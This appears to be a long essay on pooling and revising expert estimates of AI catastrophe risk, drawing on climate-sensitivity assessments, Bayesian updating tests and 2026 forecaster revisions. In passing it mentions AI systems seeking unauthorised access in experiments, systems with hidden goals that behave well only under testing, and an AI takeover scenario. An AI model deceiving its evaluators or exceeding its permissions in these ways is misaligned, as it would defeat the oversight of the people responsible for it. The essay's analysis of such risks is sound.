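A test made up of benchmark scores from the last few years would mostly measure who expected language models to improve so quickly. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters would have lost weight on such a test, and its experts would have lost weight on one about the cost of hydrogen. A fairer test would cover the later steps to a catastrophe as well as the technology. For example, it could ask:

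- how often an AI system sought unauthorised access in an experiment whose results are not yet public
- how many serious AI incidents companies will report to a particular regulator next year
- how many months governments took to pass new laws after a set of past industrial disasters
- how much damage next year's costliest cyberattack will do

Both sceptics and worried experts should approve the questions before anyone answers them. Otherwise each side can reasonably suspect the other of choosing questions that would favour its own view.

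Such a test would still mainly measure whether people give ranges of the right width for ordinary quantities. The experts' estimates of catastrophe are probabilities of one unprecedented event, and in the tournament short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with them. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, also call the method fairly demanding, and qualified experts are already hard to recruit. The results might justify ignoring someone whose ranges nearly always miss the true value, but they would be a poor reason to give one expert on AI catastrophe all the weight.

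### What one number hides

Pooling is least informative when experts form two camps. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%. The average of these medians is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Neither resembles what a typical member of either camp believes. The median of all the participants would depend on recruitment. The organisers invited 11 people from each side, so if the camps' answers did not overlap, one more sceptic would have made the median a sceptic's answer.

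More discussion is unlikely to get the two sides to agree on a combined estimate, since the tournament that Karger and colleagues studied did little to change either side's views.

Averaging the end points of ranges can be even more misleading. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Cooke and colleagues point out that averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow as the originals and overlaps neither. The same happens with two of the climate sensitivity estimates discussed earlier. Lewis's 66% range is 1.75 to 2.7 °C, and that of Hansen and colleagues is 4.2 to 5.4 °C. Averaging the end points gives about 3.0 to 4.1 °C, which looks confident but, by either estimate, probably excludes the true value. Averaging the full distributions avoids this, because the result has one peak near 2.2 °C and another near 4.8 °C.

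Averaging can also go wrong when experts estimate a risk in steps. Suppose one expert gives the first step an 80% chance and the second 10%, and another gives them 10% and 80%. Both put the total risk at 8%. But averaging their estimates gives 45% for each step, and multiplying those averages gives a total risk of about 20%. Murray and colleagues avoid this in their models of cyberattacks by drawing every number in a calculation from the same expert, then repeating the calculation with experts chosen at random. The final distribution keeps the experts' disagreements without mixing incompatible views in a single scenario.

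When each expert gives a single probability of catastrophe, the organiser can publish one number, an interval or all the answers. The table compares the five experts with a second panel whose outlying estimates are less extreme.

| What the organiser publishes | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Middle three answers | 1–20% | 1–20% |
| All the answers | 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 50% | 1, 1, 5, 20, 20% |
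| Average | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Both panels have the same median and interval, but their averages fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold for the precaution described earlier. Publishing the full range instead of the interval would reveal the extreme answers, but that range tends to widen as more people answer, even if opinion has not changed.

Publishing every answer with the expert's reasons takes little work and lets readers pool the numbers as they like. Readers can also use the reasons to spot someone who misread the question. Asking for lower and upper probabilities instead of single figures, as Kriegler's team did for climate tipping points, would also show how unsure each expert is.

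Governments often still need one number, for instance to compare a precaution's cost with its expected benefit. The organiser should choose the pooling method before seeing the experts' answers, because someone choosing afterwards could get anything from 4% to 15% out of the same five estimates.

### Combining evidence instead of opinions

The 2020 climate assessment scored how well each possible sensitivity fitted the evidence from clouds, recent warming and past climates, then multiplied the scores. This can narrow a range in a way averaging opinions can't. Suppose one estimate of sensitivity is 2 °C and another is 4 °C, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Multiplying the curves gives an estimate of 3 °C with a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, while averaging them gives the same estimate with a standard deviation of about 1.4 °C.

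| How the two estimates are combined | Middle | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| As opinions, by averaging the distributions | 3 °C | 1.4 °C |
| As independent evidence, by multiplying them | 3 °C | 0.7 °C |

Multiplying gives a range half as wide because a value has to fit both sets of observations. A sensitivity of 1 °C fits the first estimate fairly well but the second very badly, so it becomes unlikely. Averaging opinions cannot rule it out this way, because an expert who finds 1 °C plausible might be right, and the pooled distribution has to allow for that. Asking a hundred more people who have read the same papers would measure the average opinion more precisely, but it would not improve our understanding of the climate.

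As with the 2020 assessment, the narrower range is justified only if the estimates do not share a mistake.

Similar arithmetic applies to a yes-or-no event, except that evidence moves the probability instead of narrowing a range. Suppose two experts both start from a 1% chance of catastrophe. One learns of a test result that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and raises the estimate to 2.9%. The other learns of an unrelated incident that is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and raises it to 3.9%. Averaging their estimates gives 3.4%. If they shared their evidence, both should say 10.8%, because the two findings together multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 12.

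Extremizing estimates that larger figure from the experts' answers alone, which requires guessing how much of their evidence overlaps. Asking the experts what they have seen, and how strongly each observation changed their minds, would replace part of the guess.

The experts would then have to agree on what an observation means. If an AI system behaves well in every test, one expert may see this as good evidence of safety. Another may reply that a system pursuing hidden goals would also behave well in tests, so the result is almost as likely if the system is dangerous and should barely change their risk estimates. AI researchers have no accepted theory for settling this dispute, comparable to the physics that climate scientists share.

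Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update as test results and incident reports come in. Large networks require heavy computation, and someone still has to supply the probabilities that link one event to the next. When experts supply them, the way the network combines evidence depends on their opinions.

The method should work best on small parts of the problem. Murray and colleagues want to preregister their models' predictions for experiments that compare how well people perform hacking tasks with and without AI. Several independent experiments could justify a narrower range for one step of an attack, as cloud observations did for one climate feedback. The chance that a successful attack would grow into a global catastrophe would still be a matter of opinion, and an analyst could only pool people's estimates.

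## When should a published estimate be revised, and by whom?

Whoever publishes an estimate of AI risk has to decide when new evidence justifies changing it. The history of climate sensitivity shows that an estimate can stay steady because of habit, honest uncertainty or a good first guess, so steadiness alone does not prove that anyone is ignoring evidence. A partial test is to compare how much the estimate has moved with how much a rational person's estimate should move on average, according to probability theory.

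### How far a rational estimate moves

A rational person's possible future probabilities should average to their current one, as in the interview questions about the value of future climate research. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and is waiting for the result of a major safety test. The expert thinks there is a 25% chance that the result will raise the estimate to 14% and a 75% chance that the result will lower it to 2%. The average is 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 2%, which is 5%.

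Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0 or 100%. For a rational person, over any period:

expected movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

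The equation holds because, when a probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The person knows *p* in advance and expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so the expected value of this difference is zero. In the safety test example, both sides equal 0.0027.

When someone estimates a 5% probability of catastrophe, their uncertainty about the outcome is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. It will be zero once everyone knows whether the catastrophe happened, so a rational person should expect the squares of their revisions to add up to 0.0475 by then. A revision from 5% to 10% contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, which is a nineteenth of that total.

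This total is an average over possible futures that differ enormously. If the catastrophe never happens and the estimate falls to zero in one step, the total movement is 0.0025. If it happens without warning, the estimate jumps from 5% to 100% and the movement is 0.9025. The second case has a 5% chance but accounts for 95% of the expected movement. Someone with a rational 5% estimate could therefore easily see it hardly change for decades.

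New evidence can also make a rational person less certain. For example, raising a probability estimate from 5% to 10% increases the variance of the outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), from 0.0475 to 0.09. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty in its forecasts. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. It replied that more data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that the uncertainty could easily rise. In 2013, new evidence led the IPCC to widen its climate sensitivity range.

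### What a steady median can show

The test cannot show that a single steady estimate is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose there are 100 days left and he has a 50% chance of getting through them all without one. Each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning by about half a percentage point. If he never makes one, the estimates of an observer who reacts correctly every day will show a total movement of only about 0.003, although the expected movement was 0.25.

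An AI expert who thinks only a sudden, serious incident would reveal the danger could be in the same position. This expert should lower the estimate a little after each quiet year, but might keep answering 5% because the changes are too small to affect a round number. The steady median in the surveys of AI researchers is even weaker evidence of stubbornness, because different people answered each time.

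Showing that a single low estimate moves too much is almost as hard. If a rational person starts at 5%, their total movement (the sum of their squared changes) should reach 0.95 no more than 5% of the time. Someone who kept switching between 5% and 10% would have to switch 380 times to reach that total.

Combining many forecasts makes the test more useful. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Careless answers also add movement, but the forecasters would have had to be implausibly careless to produce a difference this large.

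As a rule of thumb, the test needs a total movement of at least 3, which is equivalent to 1,200 changes between 5% and 10%. A panel of 300 people could supply that many in a few years. But if they all answered one question about catastrophe, they would be reacting to the same news, so their changes would amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent observations. The test would work better on a panel's many short-run questions, where it could identify the people who habitually overreact.

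*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) uses an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI forecasters constantly receive weak evidence, such as each new model's test scores. They may therefore change their estimates too often in ordinary months and too little when something important happens.

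For a quantity such as climate sensitivity, the expected squared movement of the best estimate equals the expected fall in variance (the standard deviation squared). If the IPCC's likely ranges of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013 and 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021 are treated, roughly, as the middle 66% of bell curves, their standard deviations are about 1.6 and 0.8 °C. Scientists in 2013 who expected to learn this much by 2021 should have expected the middle of the range to move by about 1.4 °C, up or down, but it moved by only 0.25 °C. On these assumptions, a change that small had about a one-in-seven chance. That could easily be luck, or the IPCC may have been more certain in 2013 than the 66% assumed here, since it gave the range *at least* a 66% chance.

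### A rule fixed in advance

Forecasters can make revisions easier to check by saying beforehand what would change their minds. The expert panel's conditional estimates from 2026 are nearly a rule of this kind. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, the overall estimate would be:

overall risk = (chance of rapid progress × 10%) + (chance of slow progress × 2%)

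| Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 60% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 10% |

If new evidence raised the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 60%, the rule would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe from 4% to 6.8%. This revision would not require asking the experts about catastrophe again, and nobody could be accused of choosing the new figure to suit a policy.

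The rule also means that AI progress alone, however fast, should not raise the estimate above 10%. A forecaster who began at 4% and now says 20% must have changed their mind about something else, such as how well companies can control their systems, and should be able to say what.

That is also the rule's main weakness, because evidence about speed is often also evidence about danger. Suppose AI research accelerates because AI systems have become good at following instructions, and the experts lower their risk estimate for the rapid scenario from 10% to 7%. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is then 5%, not 6.8%. The risk estimates for the two scenarios therefore need their own reviews, though less often than the chance of rapid progress does. A real version would also need a scenario between slow and rapid. It should use each expert's own set of answers, because medians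 taken from separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

An organiser also has to define the events that trigger a revision, and a relevant event may fall outside the definition. In 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. It was right to keep to its definition, but a forecaster interested in how governments respond to danger would still have learned something from the event. A published rule should therefore allow exceptions, provided the people who make them explain why.

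### How forecasters revised in 2026

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the expert panel repeated one of its questions for the first time. The question, first asked nine months earlier, was how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

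| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's work, 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both surveys. About 74% of them stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The averages therefore hide many large revisions that nearly cancelled out. People who had watched the same nine months of progress disagreed about whether it made AI more or less important, as one might expect if they started with different ideas of what would happen.

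Following the same people removes one problem with the surveys of AI researchers, where the median could change because different people answered. But it doesn't show that the revisions were the right size. The question was also about AI's importance rather than its danger, so the institute would learn more about risk by asking the same people its catastrophe questions again.

Some of the panel's forecasts went out of date almost immediately. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

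The AI Futures Project revises more often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a tentative plan for quarterly revisions. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but felt more confident because they had added two new ways of estimating them.

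In November they made a much bigger change. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. If we count only that share, 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace was about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

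Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress this much by November. One of their responses was to keep only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. This is a legitimate use of Bayes' rule if the model is right, but a result that the model made very unlikely is also a reason to trust the model less. Suppose they had given their model a 90% chance of being right and a rival model 10%, and the rival had given the result a 30% chance. The result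 would then raise the rival's chance of being right to at least 45%. They looked for flaws in their model, without reaching firm conclusions, and compared it with simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

The estimate of 1.7 was also imprecise. 凤凰网 reports that other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.1 and 2.5 times the earlier rate. At the lower end there would be little reason to revise anything. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, so outsiders cannot check it.

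Other forecasters reacted to the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several revisions, including those of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Where these forecasters relied on METR's estimate, an error in it would make them all wrong, though readers might think they had reached the same conclusion independently.

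### Predictable mistakes

A forecaster whose errors always go in the same direction should suspect that the next revision is predictable too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

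The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The forecast came from the 2024 round of Grace's survey, so at least some of that round's results are now public.

Todd had made the same mistake. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the error. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts had often been halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on the curve these scores usually follow it is as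 big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says later forecasts were more accurate. Identifying a faulty method is a better basis for revision than adding a bit to every forecast.

Not all forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Forecasters in a separate survey, most of them junior AI professionals, were nearly right about several benchmark scores for 2025. They expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of that year, but it reached $30.4 billion.

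An out-of-date number may have contributed to that error. The survey gave participants a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on a number for OpenAI that was several months old. The true total at the start of 2025 was about $6.4 billion. The research group Epoch AI calculates that someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. That is only about a fifth of the way from the median forecast to the actual result, so the old number explains at most a small part of the error.

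People in that survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's view. In estimates of catastrophe, the errors Todd describes mainly justify a higher probability of rapid progress. They are much weaker evidence about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

### When the IPCC allows a number

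The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets rules for when to express a finding as a probability. Authors rate their confidence in a finding in five steps from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. They treat likelihood separately, and should normally give a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high.

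The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. The last column of the table suggests how questions about AI might fit.

| What the authors know | What they should publish | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or impossible to measure | A description of the evidence and agreement, with no level of confidence | The chance that humanity permanently loses control |
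| The direction of an effect but not its size | Confidence, if possible | Whether faster progress raises the risk |
| The rough order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and the assumptions | Damage from a new kind of cyberattack |
| A range | A probability for the range, if possible, and what sets its limits | Next year's losses from cybercrime |
| The probability of an event | The probability, with high confidence | Whether a model will pass a well-studied test |
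| A full probability distribution | The distribution, including its tails | A test score with a long, regular trend |

Under these rules, a panel would probably describe the evidence on human extinction from AI as "limited" and the agreement as "low", and give no percentage. The rules also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows, which would rule out an answer of 50% from someone with no opinion.

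Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors for information about unlikely outcomes that would do great harm, in words if they cannot quantify it. When one finding depends on another, they suggest judging the two separately. A panel could then say with high confidence that a certain failure would be disastrous while having little confidence about whether it will happen. This fits the conditional rule well, since the panel could publish its view of each scenario before it agreed on how likely each one is.

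The guidance also warns that authors can anchor too heavily on earlier values. It suggests that each author write down an assessment before the group discusses it, and that the group allow time to review how views change afterwards. Authors must also explain in the text how they got from the evidence to the finding, as the Charney panel did for its margins.

A strict version of these rules could keep an official panel from publishing any estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. Governments may then take a number from a newspaper, a company or a chatbot, none of which has to explain its assumptions.

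### Who could revise an AI range

Two international bodies could revise published estimates of AI risk. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Its first full edition, in January 2025, gave no probability of humans losing control of AI, but reported that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is to summarise the evidence every year without recommending policies.

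The IPCC's procedure would be too slow for revising AI risk estimates. The IPCC (2026) publishes its main assessments every five to seven years. Experts reviewed the first draft of its next report on physical science between August and October 2026, and governments will join a later round of review. The final summary of the whole assessment is due by late 2029. On a similar timetable, an AI panel that finished a report just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 might still be working on its next one.

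A slow timetable protects an estimate from overreaction to weak evidence, but it should also make each revision larger. This is because the expected total of a rational person's squared movements is the same however often they report. An estimate that typically moves by one percentage point each quarter should typically move by about five points over six years. A panel that met every six years and usually changed nothing would need to explain why so little had happened in between.

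One compromise is to review the chance of rapid progress every quarter, and the chance of catastrophe under each scenario once a year or after a serious incident. Different people could do each review. Forecasters can judge trends in public test scores, but much of the evidence about how AI is changing AI research is inside companies. METR could examine this evidence only because Anthropic gave it access. Company employees know the most, but their employers may gain or lose from a higher estimate, so employees should supply evidence but not decide the estimate.

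The best argument for one agreed range is that it would give governments a common starting point with written reasons behind it. Companies could not then simply choose the lowest published number, and campaigners could not simply choose the highest. An official range might also help a government justify precautions that voters would otherwise think alarmist.

However, an agreed range could become an anchoring device, like the range for climate sensitivity. Officials would build rules around it, experts would see it before giving their own answers, and any change would need a special justification. The danger is greater for AI because nobody has evidence comparable to cloud observations and records of past climates that could eventually force a correction. Experts' answers run from almost zero to more than 50%, so a range that covered most of them would be of little use to governments, and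 a narrower one would exclude many experts.

A panel could provide a common starting point without agreeing on a range. It could publish each member's conditional estimates, the reasons for them and the evidence that would change them, and say which differences would affect a decision. That would be harder to summarize in a headline, and some governments would still calculate an average. But anyone could see whether a later change came from new evidence, a different question or a change in the panel's membership.

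### Whether a revision changes policy

*Updating Climate Beliefs Based on Latest IPCC Report Points to Increased Willingness to Act* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2025) studies how a policymaker should react to the change in the IPCC's climate sensitivity range between 2013 and 2021. Someone who simply adopted each range would have become less willing to act, because the likely range had narrowed, but someone who combined the reports with their own earlier beliefs might have become more willing.

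Suppose a sceptical minister thinks climate sensitivity is 2 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A report that estimates it at 3 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.6 °C, would move the minister's estimate to about 2.3 °C. Halving the report's standard deviation would make it stronger evidence and move the minister to about 2.6 °C instead. A narrower range for AI risk could likewise move readers closer to its middle value, whether they had feared the worst or dismissed the danger.

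Choosing good policies may matter more than revising them whenever the estimate changes. Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026), in *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, simulated an economy under five combinations of climate policies. Policymakers adjusted their policies as estimates of sensitivity improved in some runs but not in others, and they planned for either the expected value or the worst 1% of outcomes. Adjusting to new estimates made little difference unless the true sensitivity was very high, while the choice of policies was vital. Romero-Wilcock and Wieners expect the benefit of adjusting to shrink further the longer governments do too little.

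The model contains no AI, and AI policy may not have the same delays. But some parts of AI policy also take years to build, such as a staff of inspectors who can test advanced systems. A government that waited for a higher risk estimate before hiring inspectors might not have them ready when needed, even if the estimate came in time.

When a government can adopt a precaution quickly, a revised risk estimate matters if it crosses the threshold at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe and cost a twentieth of the damage. Judged by expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the risk is above 5%, so a revision from 4% to 6.8% should change the decision. The same revision should not change the decision if the precaution cost a tenth of the damage, since it would not be worth buying at either figure, or a fiftieth, since it would be worth buying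 at both.
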